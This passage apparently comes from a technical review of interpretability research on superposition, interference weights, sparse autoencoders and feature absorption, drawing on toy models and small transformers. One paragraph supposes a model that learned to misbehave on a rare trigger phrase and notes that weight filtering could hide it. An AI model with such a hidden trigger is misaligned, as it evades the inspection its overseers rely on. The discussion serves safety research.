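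Compressed sensing can't be relied on to recover the real weights, even though they, like the features, are sparse. It assumes that the compressed weights are sums of the real ones, and Olah and colleagues give an example where they aren't. Two features that share one dimension as an antipodal pair must each be doubled. A single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding the weights of the two circuits would give 4.

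### Learning which weights to keep

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) tried a more direct approach on the harder toy model. The method learns a score for every virtual weight by gradient descent. Each training step picks a random number k, mostly keeps the k weights with the highest scores, fades the rest towards zero, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. Because k keeps changing, the result is a single ranking that should work however many weights we keep. The method is named after Russian dolls because the sets of kept weights nest inside one another.

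The researchers' one change to the toy model was to fix the compressing matrix at random values and train only the part that reads the features back out, because this reproduced the published patterns most consistently. They argued that ablating one weight at a time misses interactions between weights, so they kept the top k weights, set the rest to zero, and measured the loss for many values of k.

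Matryoshka attribution and an existing gradient-based method both did far better than the four heuristics. The best version of Matryoshka attribution found subsets of weights that gave a lower loss than the whole network. This supports the noise view, at least in a toy model, because removing connections while leaving the features alone improved the behaviour.

The method could reach the lowest loss without recovering the true circuit, because a search trained to reduce the loss can drop any weight whose removal happens to help, including a real one. The gradient-based method was best at identifying which weights belonged to A. Reducing the loss and identifying the right weights seem to be close aims in this toy model, but the ranking that gave the lowest loss wasn't the one that best matched the known connections. In a trained language model, we could check only the loss.

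### A transformer with 331 million virtual weights

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied the question in a transformer trained on English text and code. The model has about 2.9 million parameters, with one layer, four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Each part of the network reads from and adds to a vector of 256 numbers called the residual stream.

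The researchers trained a transcoder with 4,096 latents to replace the neurons, then multiplied the weights along every path between tokens, positions, latents and logits. This gave six families of virtual weights.

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to logit | 21 million |
| Current token or position to latent | 21 million |
| Latent to logit | 17 million |
| Attended token or position to logit, through four heads | 84 million |
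| Attended token or position to latent, through four heads | 84 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions to attention scores, in four heads | 105 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. The expanded model computes exactly what the original does, apart from the transcoder's errors, which the researchers add back separately.

They then scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

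effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists the weight's contributions to all the logits, and p lists the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. Var_p is the variance of those contributions, weighted by the probabilities. If the weight adds the same amount to every logit, the probabilities don't change and the variance is correctly zero. E averages over about 537 million tokens of training text. The result estimates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight, in nats, the unit of loss under natural logarithms.

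For a weight w that feeds a single logit j from a source with activation s, the score becomes ½w² E[s²p_j(1 − p_j)]. With w = 2 and s = 1, the score is 0.5 if the model gives token j a probability of 0.5, but only 0.0002 if the probability is 0.0001. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect because the other paths have already made its token very unlikely.

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when we ablate the weight, so a negative value means the weight does harm. Suppose a weight adds 1 to the logit of some token, which ends up with a probability of 0.2. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.865 if that token comes next and lowers it by 0.135 if another token does. The weight therefore helps on average only if its token comes next more than 13.5% of the time. Even a helpful weight makes the model slightly worse on many inputs, and Turner and colleagues needed a lot of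 text to tell whether most weights helped or harmed on average.

### The largest weight from "IN"

One of the researchers' examples is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", but no single path ranks it first. The direct path from the current token and position favours " Mrs", the attention path favours "ely", and the path through the neurons favours "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three paths score it fairly highly.

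The largest direct weight from the token "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight worsens any prediction it affects. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", because the other paths push "utions" down. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, the top ones all pointed to plausible upper-case endings, with "T" first and "E" second.

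This path is the best single piece of evidence for the view because it runs from one known token to another and involves no transcoder. In most trained networks, a strange connection could instead come from a badly recovered feature. The researchers believe this path is the first interference weight demonstrated in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

Some large weights make sense without any filtering. For example, one latent responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights connect it to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as " European".

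A latent for the ends of words in French and other European languages was harder to clean up. Its largest weights pointed to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moved those down the list, but some of the most harmful weights stayed mixed in with the helpful ones. Effectiveness shows only that a weight changes the predictions, and some weights that change them noticeably are harmful.

### A newline latent that seems to track position

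Another latent is active on newlines, mostly in code with repeated declarations. If we rank its incoming weights by size, the largest positive ones come from positions in the text, which wrongly suggests that the latent responds to how far into the document the model is. The weight from the newline token is weak and easy to miss.

Position affects this latent by two routes, directly and through attention. Turner and colleagues measured both inputs across 271 stretches of text and found that when one goes up by 1, the other goes down by about 0.99. Their sum is therefore roughly constant, and even at its largest it supplies only about 30% of what the latent needs to become active. Each set of weights accurately describes its own route, but someone who looked at only one would get a false account of the latent.

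The weights that matter most are negative and come from other whitespace tokens. Attention gives the latent a similar boost on newlines and on other whitespace in code, and the direct weights then cancel the boost for everything except newlines. As an invented example, suppose the latent needs an input of 4 to activate and attention supplies 5. If the direct weight is 0.2 for a newline and −3 for a space, the totals are 5.2 and 2, so only the newline activates the latent. A researcher who looked for the strongest positive connection would miss this mechanism because it depends on inhibition.

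### How many weights are left

These examples could be unusual, so Turner and colleagues also looked at the network as a whole. They measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights spread across the full range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight exceeded every harmful one by a factor of ten or more.

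This makes sense, because training puts strong pressure on a harmful weight that often changes the predictions and little on one that hardly ever does. It also means that the connections in this network that affect the predictions most are trustworthy, even though those with the largest weights aren't.

The researchers then removed weights from the whole network, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text that the model hadn't seen.

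| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Guessing evenly among all 4,096 tokens gives a loss of 8.32, and the trained model has a loss of 3.38. Removing 70% of the virtual weights therefore loses about 0.2% of the improvement from training. Removing weights in order of size instead does much more damage. But keeping only 1% of the weights, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, made performance much worse.

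Better filters wouldn't necessarily help much. In a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness, which would be about 158 million weights across the whole network. Many of these have tiny effects that could be noise, but the statistically clear cases alone still amount to tens of percent. That would leave tens of millions of connections to interpret in a single-layer network.

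Fewer weights are needed if we give up some that help only a little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, would preserve 90% of the summed positive helpfulness. That is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Preserving 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million. These figures add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so they don't measure how a model with only those weights would perform.

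The sample also gives a rough estimate of the harm from interference: the harmful effects added up to about 8% of the helpful ones. Scaled up to 331 million weights, the harm comes to nearly 0.5 nats, assuming that the effects add and that the small sample represents the network well. Nobody has checked this by removing all the harmful weights, because measuring every weight's helpfulness takes a lot of computation even in a model this small. Removing weights by effectiveness doesn't test the estimate, since it discards small helpful weights along with small harmful ones. When weights were removed this way, the loss rose at each of the three levels in the table.

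### Necessary but not sufficient

Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference weights is "necessary but not sufficient" for reading a network's circuits from its weights. They suspect the remaining difficulty comes from the basis, the set of units between which we draw connections. The same computation can require many connections in one basis and few in another.

They suggest, for example, that the model might follow a rule that tokens ending one word lead to tokens beginning another. Suppose 500 tokens can end a word and 1,500 can begin one. Connecting the tokens directly takes 750,000 weights, all of them helpful. Adding one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word" reduces this to 2,001 connections: 500 into the first unit, 1,500 out of the second and one between them. A filter that only deletes weights can't find this simpler description, because the description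 uses units that aren't in the original list.

The basis could be better. Turner and colleagues say that several of their transcoder's latents are polysemantic, and that the four attention heads probably are too. They hope their measurements will help researchers recognise a better basis if someone finds one, because most of the weights in such a basis should be useless or harmful, leaving a small set to interpret. One family of methods, parameter decomposition, looks for new units in the network's weights instead of its activations.

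But helpful weights would also be dense if the network had no sparse description to find. The experiments don't separate these explanations. If every dense result is attributed to the basis, the idea of a sparse underlying network becomes hard to test. The example of "IN" and "utions" holds under either explanation, because that weight is harmful whatever the rest of the network looks like.

### Can we ignore interference weights?

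Some connections, called interference weights, are only by-products of compression. Olah and colleagues argue that whether we need to understand them depends on what we want to know. Interference weights do exist in the network and may be one cause of adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a model fail, so anyone studying such failures has to include them. But they don't lower the loss, so training doesn't select for them. For alignment, which concerns the aims and behaviour that a model has learned, Olah and colleagues think we could probably study the real weights without the interference weights.

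This would make the problem much easier, but the authors write that the claim "warrants serious scrutiny" and that they aren't fully convinced of it. They think it is quite likely to be true, or at least that interference weights matter much less for alignment than real ones. They also suggest that the possibility of analysing whole networks mechanistically may depend on whether the claim is true.

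One reason for doubt is that a connection's usefulness depends on the data. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many virtual weights that had no effect across millions of tokens because the two features they connect were never active together. An unusual prompt, or a researcher steering one of the features, could still activate both. The connection would then affect the model's behaviour, even though training had not shaped it for that purpose.

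Filtering can also remove weights that training did shape. Suppose a model has learned to behave badly in response to a phrase that appears once in a billion tokens. The weights behind this behaviour have an average effectiveness close to zero, so they could easily be among the 70% that we can delete with almost no effect on the model's performance. Reading weights was appealing partly because they also cover inputs that nobody thought to test. We lose some of that advantage when we choose which weights to read by averaging over a dataset, and rare behaviour often matters most for safety.

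According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year the team has shifted its main effort, for now, towards work that could improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons include that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that the team increasingly has to investigate specific cases of misbehaviour. To explain one such case, researchers need to know what influenced the model on that occasion, which is a much smaller task than interpreting every connection in the network.

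## The view that overlap is part of the computation

The two views above treat interference as a problem, either for reading out features or for interpreting the weights between them. A third view is that networks also use overlap to compute. If so, removing the interference would remove part of the computation, and a feature's effect would depend on which other features are active with it. Interpreting features one at a time would then be misleading, even if the list of features were correct.

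### Where training puts the overlap

In the basic toy network, features are active independently, so there is no reason for one pair to overlap more than another. But Elhage and colleagues found that when features are correlated, those that occur together tend to end up at right angles, and those that never occur together tend to end up pointing in opposite directions.

They also trained a larger network with 20 features and 10 dimensions. The features formed two sets of ten, and the features in each set switched on and off together. Each set spread over ten nearly perpendicular directions, so almost all the overlap was between the sets. When only one set is active, its features hardly interfere with one another. If trained networks behave the same way, researchers could treat some kinds of input as free of superposition, even though the network as a whole isn't. In the experiment by Olah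 and colleagues with two sets of features, the very large negative weights were also between the sets.

Correlated features can also merge. When six features in a plane are grouped into three pairs that always occur together, their directions form a hexagon with each pair side by side. Six independent features would not form this shape. As Elhage and colleagues made the features more common, the pairs merged one at a time, each into a single direction. All six features stayed separate when they were active up to about 5% of the time, and all three pairs had merged by about 25%.

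Correlated inputs also make separate training runs produce more similar results. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained ten networks at each setting and compared the angles between their class directions. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the average correlation between the angles in pairs of networks was 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.80 under the strongest correlation pattern they tried. This is another reason not to treat agreement between runs as proof that a weight is real.

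These results show that the overlap depends on the data, but they don't yet show that it is useful for computation. Pointing two features in opposite directions because they never occur together only saves space.

### Interference that carries signal

Interference helps when the features that cause it also predict the feature we are reading. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* makes this precise by rearranging the readout formula. Without the bias and the ReLU, the estimate x'_i is ‖W_i‖²x_i plus the interference, so

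interference on feature i = (1 − ‖W_i‖²) x_i − (x_i − x'_i)

The last bracket is the reconstruction error. If correlations confine the data to m dimensions or fewer, a linear network can reduce this error to zero. The interference is then proportional to the feature's own value, so it adds to the signal.

In an idealised example, a network represents twelve features, one for each month, in two dimensions. Their directions are 30 degrees apart around a circle, and each has a squared length of 1/6. If the features' values, measured from their averages, follow a cosine wave around the year, the network recovers all twelve exactly. Five sixths of each recovered value comes from interference from the other eleven months, so subtracting that interference as noise would leave only one sixth of the signal.

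This arrangement also needs smaller weights. The twelve squared lengths add up to 2, whereas they would add up to 12 if every feature were stored at full length. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights used in training many networks, favours the smaller total.

The researchers tested the idea on twelve on-off features whose correlations followed a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, a ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, much as a linear network did. With six to ten dimensions, it used antipodal pairs instead, and with twelve, it gave every feature its own dimension. The same data can therefore produce interference that carries signal or that the ReLU filters out, depending on how many dimensions the network has.

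The next experiment used real words as features. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the network had to reproduce this record through a narrower layer. When that layer had 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle in calendar order. This reflects the text, where January appears more often with December and February than with August. No two months were at right angles, yet a linear readout recovered them with an R² of 0.98. For two independent features that point in opposite directions, no linear readout can exceed an R² of 0.5.

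The direction for "Christmas" lines up with the directions for the months it tends to appear with. On its own, the word produces an output of about 0.2 where 1 would be correct, and words such as "December" and "Day" raise that output. If a text mentions all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancel, because their directions go all the way round the circle. In the triangle, the same kind of cancellation hid features that were present, but here it prevents a false output for "Christmas" when the word is absent.

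The network relies even more on context to recover "Beatles". It barely recovers the word when no other word is present, but the R² is above 0.5 on ordinary text. The other words made the output more accurate in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles". When similar words appear without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppress false positives.

If interference were only noise, each feature should be easiest to read when it is alone. These words are easier to read alongside others, which makes them the clearest evidence for the view that overlap is part of the computation. However, the task was to reproduce a list of words, and the other words in a list help predict each one, so part of the output for "Beatles" is a guess based on its neighbours.

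Most words still needed filtering. In a layer with 800 dimensions, a linear readout reached the R² threshold of 0.5 for the 522 most common words, but another 4,073 needed a nonlinear readout.

Geometry that groups words by meaning can also give a false impression of what a network represents. Words that the network recovered poorly, with an R² below 0.3, still clustered with words of similar meaning. Someone who found an astronomy term among other astronomy terms might conclude that the network represents that specific term, when the layer mostly represents the general topic.

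### Two neurons that only make sense together

These networks only have to store words and read them back. The absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues is a small example of computation in which neurons depend on each other. One neuron adds 4 to the output for feature b whenever feature a is 1, and another cancels this interference by lowering that output.

Read separately, these weights suggest two contradictory rules, that a excites b and that a inhibits b, but the task contains neither. Ablating the inhibiting neuron would seem to confirm that a normally inhibits b, because the output for b would jump to 4 whenever a is 1.

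Together, the neurons can compute |b| when a is also present, which neither does alone. Suppose a is positive, b is negative, and the inhibiting neuron subtracts exactly 4a. The first neuron reads a with weight 2 and b with weight −1/2, so its activation is 2a + |b|/2. It writes to the output for b with weight 2, which makes that output 2(2a + |b|/2) − 4a = |b|. The trained network inhibits the output for b more strongly than this, which is safer when b is absent but can suppress that output when b is present.

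Many neurons in these networks had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for one or more others. Their strongest activations would come almost entirely from the primary feature, so a researcher who looked only at top examples would miss the other features.

This supports a modest version of the view. A neuron's effect can depend on another neuron, so single neurons are poor units of explanation. But a and b keep their meanings throughout, and the inhibiting neuron's role is to keep their outputs separate.

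### Computing many ANDs with shared neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) analyses how many neurons a network could save by sharing them. The layer it studies receives m on-off features and computes the AND of every pair, which is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, since ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) is 1 only when both features are on. For 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons.

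Their construction instead gives each neuron a random subset of the features and a bias of −1, so a neuron is active when at least two features in its subset are on. To check whether features 1 and 2 are both on, we average all the neurons that read both. Suppose there are 20 of these, and one of them also reads feature 7. If only features 1 and 2 are on, all 20 neurons have a value of 1, so their average is 1. If only features 1 and 7 are on, one of the 20 is active, so the average is 0.05 instead of 0.

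A neuron that reads 50 features takes part in 1,225 ANDs, so no short label could describe it. Ablating it would slightly weaken each of them.

If each of the m input features has its own dimension, the number of neurons needed for a given accuracy grows only as a power of log m. If the inputs are in superposition too, about m^(2/3) neurons are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Hänni and colleagues also extended the approach to deep networks by adding layers that correct accumulated errors.

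They also proved that if a layer with random weights is wide enough, we can very probably read the AND of any two features from its activations before any training. A successful linear probe therefore doesn't show that a network uses what the probe detects.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a limit on these savings. It considers networks whose inputs and outputs are both in superposition, and whose parameters can be set to compute any list of M ANDs. There are so many possible lists that specifying one takes on the order of M log M bits, which the parameters must hold. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n must be at least on the order of √(M log M).

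Adler and Shavit also gave a construction that needs only slightly more neurons, on the order of √M log M. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a million ANDs would take about a thousand neurons. A layer that only had to store a million features could be far narrower, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with width.

These theorems show that such computation is possible, but they don't establish whether training produces it. They cover on-off features with only a few active at once, and the savings may appear only in very wide layers. In the proof by Hänni and colleagues for input features that each have their own dimension, the number of neurons is proportional to (log m)^8 for m features. With natural logarithms and a constant of one, 1,000 features would need about 5 million neurons, ten times as many as using one neuron for each pair of features.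 Smaller layers may work in practice, since the proof wasn't designed to find the smallest number.

### A loss advantage with another cause

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. They gave it 50 ReLU neurons and 100 rarely active inputs, and trained it to output x_i + ReLU(x_i) for each input. A residual connection carried the inputs directly to the output, so the neurons only had to compute ReLU(x_i).

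The obvious strategy for a network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons is to give one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignore the other 50. The trained network used several neurons for each input and had a lower loss. Braun and colleagues interpreted it as computing 100 functions with 50 neurons, which they called compressed computation. They left open whether this was computation in superposition, because they suspected that it depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition does.

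The residual connection turned out to be the explanation. Each input entered the network as a random direction in 1,000 dimensions, and the network read its outputs along the same directions. Random directions in such a space typically have dot products of about 0.03 in magnitude, so the residual connection also carried a little of every input to every other output. The neurons could therefore reduce the loss by responding to this mixing as well as by computing ReLUs.

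Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, separated the two effects. In their analysis, the neurons were in effect learning ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the inputs. The advantage grew with the size of M and vanished when they removed M. The neurons' directions were concentrated in the subspace associated with M's 50 largest eigenvalues, which suggests that they followed the mixing rather than the individual inputs.

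The researchers misattributed the behaviour even though they had designed the task themselves. The network did achieve a lower loss than the obvious strategy, but the advantage came from a linear side effect of their setup. The lower loss showed only that the network was using some other strategy. Removing the suspected cause provided evidence of what that strategy was.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then found a version of the task that does produce a shared code. They removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x), and raised each error to the fourth power instead of squaring it.

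A model that computes one of two features perfectly and misses the other by 1 has a total loss of 1, whether errors are squared or raised to the fourth power. If it misses both by 0.7, the loss is 0.98 with squares but only 0.48 with fourth powers. The higher exponent therefore strongly favours spreading the error over all the features, which requires them to share neurons.

| Network | Target for the 50 neurons | Error | Result |
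|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | ReLU(x) plus an unintended mixing term | Squared | Beats the obvious strategy by using the mixing term |
| Same task without the mixing term | ReLU(x) | Squared | Computes 50 features and ignores 50 |
| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | ReLU(x) | Fourth power | Computes all 100 features about equally well |

The loss in the last row was about 1/28 of the obvious strategy's loss. Every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, gave the same kind of solution.

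In this network, each feature strongly excites only 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. The set of neurons that a feature strongly excites works as its codeword. To test this, the researchers took the activations that one feature produces and placed them on another feature's neurons. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the largest output was for the feature whose neurons now held the activations.

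They also rebuilt the network from the codewords and three numbers: a weight for neurons in a codeword, a weight for all other neurons, and a scale for the readout. The rebuilt network's loss was only 1.13 times the original's. The gap comes from variations in the individual weights that they only partly understand. These tests give much stronger support than a loss advantage because they measure the effect of changing the proposed mechanism.

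This network does compute in superposition, but its overlaps still increase its error. In hand-designed codes, reducing the overlap between codewords lowered the loss from 1.67 to 1.12 times the original network's loss. The trained network also outputs only about 81% of the correct value for an active feature, because scaling down the outputs reduces the false readings that shared neurons cause. Its features share neurons without improving one another's outputs, which is compatible with treating interference as noise.

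### Mechanisms in the weights as units

If features share neurons and their directions overlap, neurons and directions may not be the best units for analysing a network. Braun and colleagues propose using mechanisms instead, meaning parts of the weights that each do one job. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes the network's weights as a sum of components, each of which can include weights from many neurons and several layers. For example, if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, one component should hold this fact, and deleting it should not change the network's output on inputs that don't use the fact.

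The method trains the components to add up to the original weights. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, runs the network with only the most important ones, and penalises any difference from the original output. It also favours simple components, which read from and write to few directions.

On the basic toy network, the natural mechanism for feature i is column i of W, with zeros everywhere else. The method recovered the directions of these columns almost perfectly, both for five features in two dimensions and for 40 in ten. But the components were about 6% to 11% too short, and the method was difficult to get working on the five-feature network, probably because its features interfere so much. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition can't recover these mechanisms, because they give at most as many components as the layer has dimensions.

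On the 50-neuron network, the method produced a component for each of the 100 inputs. Ablating half the components usually changed the output little if the researchers kept the ones for the active inputs, although some components also helped process a second input. When the neurons were divided between two layers, more components mixed two inputs.

The work on the mixing term makes the result on the 50-neuron network harder to interpret. Braun and colleagues judged the components against 100 separate ReLU computations, but the network's low loss had come from mixing its inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their network as a new test for parameter decomposition methods, including stochastic parameter decomposition, a successor to Braun and colleagues' method that ablates components at random during training.

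Olah and colleagues question the assumption that mechanisms add up to the network's weights. Their antipodal pair, in which a single weight of 2 doubles both features, also challenges this assumption. We could split that weight into "double a" and "double b", with a weight of 1 each, but then deleting "double b" would halve the output for a even when b is absent. This violates the requirement that deleting unused mechanisms has no effect.

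Another option is to treat the single weight as one mechanism that doubles whichever feature is present. Olah and colleagues see the appeal of this but argue that it works less well when the features aren't exactly opposite, because the features then share weights only partly and need different values. In some cases, a shared weight may be closer to the maximum of the separate weights than to their sum. In such networks, no method that splits the weights into a sum could recover the separate mechanisms.

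### Could a better basis restore the parts?

A network may use overlap and still be decomposable if we choose different units. *Spectral Superposition* points out that features interfere only when they share a subspace, so we could treat a whole pentagon of five features as one two-dimensional unit. If each feature is either on or off, a pentagon has 32 combinations to check. A hundred pentagons at right angles to one another would have 3,200, whereas 500 features without this structure would have 2^500.

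One-dimensional features may be enough to produce the circle of months, although some researchers had taken such circles as evidence against them. In "From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry", twelve ordinary on-off features formed a circle once the network had to compress them. The overlap helped reconstruction, and a linear readout could still recover each month as a separate feature.

In other cases, there are better units than the features we started with. The same researchers trained a network on pairs drawn from 1,000 US cities to predict the compass direction from one to the other. The training data had no correlations between cities that could explain how the network arranged the directions representing them, but it had learned something like a map. A linear readout fitted on some of the cities recovered the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98.

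Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. Describing this layer city by city takes a thousand overlapping directions, but two coordinates per city explain most of what the network does. The overlap is useful here because it reflects where the cities are, and the network is still decomposable.

Choosing the wrong units would also lead researchers to misattribute behaviour when they steer a model. Strengthening a feature for Arabic should make Arabic more strongly present, but increasing a coordinate changes a city's represented location. A researcher who mistook the coordinate direction for a feature that marks one city would misread the result.

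In these examples, the researchers knew enough about the task to guess what the better units might be. When we don't know what a network is computing, we need to test a proposed basis separately. For example, we can check whether it predicts what happens when we change several units together on inputs that weren't used to choose the basis.

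## Do the features that tools recover act as their labels say?

All three views rely on units recovered from a network, most often the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Someone who labels a latent "Arabic" is claiming at least that the latent is active when the text is Arabic and that changing it changes how the model handles Arabic. Both claims are easiest to check in a toy model, because we know which features are present in every input.

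### Matching latents to known features

Bal trained a toy network with 32 features and 8 dimensions, in which each feature was active on 5% of inputs and 0.9 times as important as the one before. The network represented the 22 most important features and dropped the other ten. Bal then trained TopK sparse autoencoders with 128 latents on the hidden layer.

Bal matched features to latents using cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions after rescaling both to length 1. It is 1 if the directions are the same and −1 if they are opposite. Bal counted a feature as recovered if its closest latent had a cosine of at least 0.90, ignoring the sign. Bal then tested what each matched latent did, a step that many evaluations leave out.

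The first test used 500 inputs containing only the target feature and checked whether the latent was ever active. The second ablated the latent and compared the fall in the target feature's output with the average change in the other outputs. Bal calls this ratio specificity. A value near 1 means the ablation affected the target about as much as the other outputs. The third test forced the latent on when the feature was absent and measured specificity in the same way.

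Bal ran these tests on a good autoencoder, with 4 latents active per input, and a deliberately poor one, with 13.

| | Good autoencoder (k = 4) | Poor autoencoder (k = 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Represented features with a matching latent | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Matching latents that were never active for their feature | 2 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Median ablation specificity (including a few matches for dropped features) | 134 | 68 |
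| Correlation between cosine and log specificity, for active latents | 0.86 | 0.47 |

Most matches in the good autoencoder were excellent. But two of its latents were never active for their features, even though their cosines were 0.9997 and 0.9998. An evaluation based on cosine alone would have ranked them among the best matches. Cosine was also a worse guide to causal effects in the poor autoencoder, where we would most want to detect bad matches.

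These counts come from one training run per autoencoder, so they don't establish a general rate. The poor autoencoder's results were particularly unstable. In earlier runs with the same setting, only about 11% of the represented features had a matching latent, compared with 18 of 22 (82%) here. When Bal ran the same code on Windows instead of Linux, the number of silent latents rose from 3 to 4, because one latent was so close to the TopK cut-off that rounding differences decided whether it was active.

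### A latent that can steer a feature but not detect it

The silent latents have a geometric cause. Features 1 and 8 in Bal's network are antipodal, meaning they point in opposite directions along the same line. Latent 78 points along W_1, so its cosine is close to 1 with feature 1 and close to −1 with feature 8. If we ignore the sign, both features count as recovered.

Suppose the latent reads and writes along W_1 and has no bias. If feature 1 alone is present at 0.8, the latent's value is 0.8. If feature 8 alone is present at 0.8, the layer holds −0.8 W_1, so the latent receives −0.8 and its ReLU outputs zero. In Bal's tests, latent 78 was active on every input containing only feature 1 and on none containing only feature 8. Anyone using it to detect feature 8 would miss every case and get a false alarm whenever feature 1 appeared alone. Ablating it has no effect on feature 8 either, since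 the latent is already at zero.

Steering still works if we set the latent to −1, because the decoder then adds −W_1, which is almost exactly W_8. This raised feature 8's output with a specificity of 310, one of the highest values in the audit. However, the encoder can never produce −1, so the result shows what a researcher can do with the direction, not what the latent does in normal use. Turning a latent on usually means setting it to +1, which here would push feature 8 down. Bal's first version of the steering test mistakenly used +1 and measured no effect.

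The same explanation covers all five silent latents in the table. Better training would not remove the problem, because a better autoencoder fits the shared line more precisely and brings the cosine even closer to −1. The problem is partly due to the scoring rule, which ignores the cosine's sign. If we kept the sign, −0.9997 would clearly not be a match, and we would know to look for another latent that represents feature 8.

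Bal also tried the audit on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small. This model has no known features to compare against, so for each of 83 concepts Bal wrote eight prompts about the concept and eight that were not, and used the difference between the two sets' average activations as the concept's direction. Even with the matching threshold lowered to a cosine of 0.5, only 7 concepts had a matching latent, and 1 of those 7 latents was never active on its concept's prompts. With only seven cases, the true rate of such inactive latents could be anywhere from below 1% to above 50%.

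A single latent was the closest match for 8 of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The latent may be polysemantic, but the overlap could also come from errors in the estimated concept directions, since eight prompts give only a rough estimate of each one.

### Absorption

A latent can also fail to fire on some inputs that match its label because another latent fires in its place. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) shows that this tends to happen when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so a latent for "short" can fire in place of the latent for words that start with S.

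They prove it with two features whose directions are at right angles. Let W_1 stand for "starts with S" and W_2 for "short", each with value 1 when present, and let δ be a number between 0 and 1. The autoencoder has two latents, with encoder directions e and decoder directions d:

e_1 = W_1 − δW_2, d_1 = W_1

e_2 = W_2, d_2 = W_2 + δW_1

When δ is 0, each latent represents one feature. As δ grows, the "short" latent includes more of the "starts with S" direction, and the "starts with S" latent activates less on "short".

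| Input | Layer | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another word starting with S | W_1 | 1 | 0 | W_1 |
| "short" | W_1 + W_2 | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)W_1 + (W_2 + δW_1) = W_1 + W_2 |

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the total activity on "short" is 2 − δ, which falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1. A penalty on total activity therefore pushes training towards δ = 1, where the first latent is active on words that start with S, except "short".

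Suppose "short" makes up 5% of inputs and other words starting with S make up 20%. The average total activity is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with it. If the penalty also multiplies each activity by the length of its decoder direction, absorption still lowers the penalty, but only from 0.30 to 0.27, because d_2 has a length of √2 when δ = 1.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the result by training an autoencoder on four features at right angles to one another in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature appeared only with another, at the frequencies in the example above, the autoencoder learned the absorbed version. Absorption also occurred when only 95% of the specific feature's appearances coincided with the general one, with the general latent's activity falling from 1 to 0.67 on inputs containing both.

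There was no superposition in these experiments, so the autoencoder alone caused the misattribution. The activations were a plain sum of separate features, but the sparsity penalty made a latent's meaning depend on which other features were present. This complicates the disagreement between the three views, because such dependence could be mistaken for evidence that the network isn't decomposable.

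### The missing S in "short"

The same thing happens in Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google. In one published autoencoder for its third layer, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. Chanin and colleagues noticed that it does not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe on the layer correctly identifies its first letter. Another latent, 1085, activates on variants of "short".

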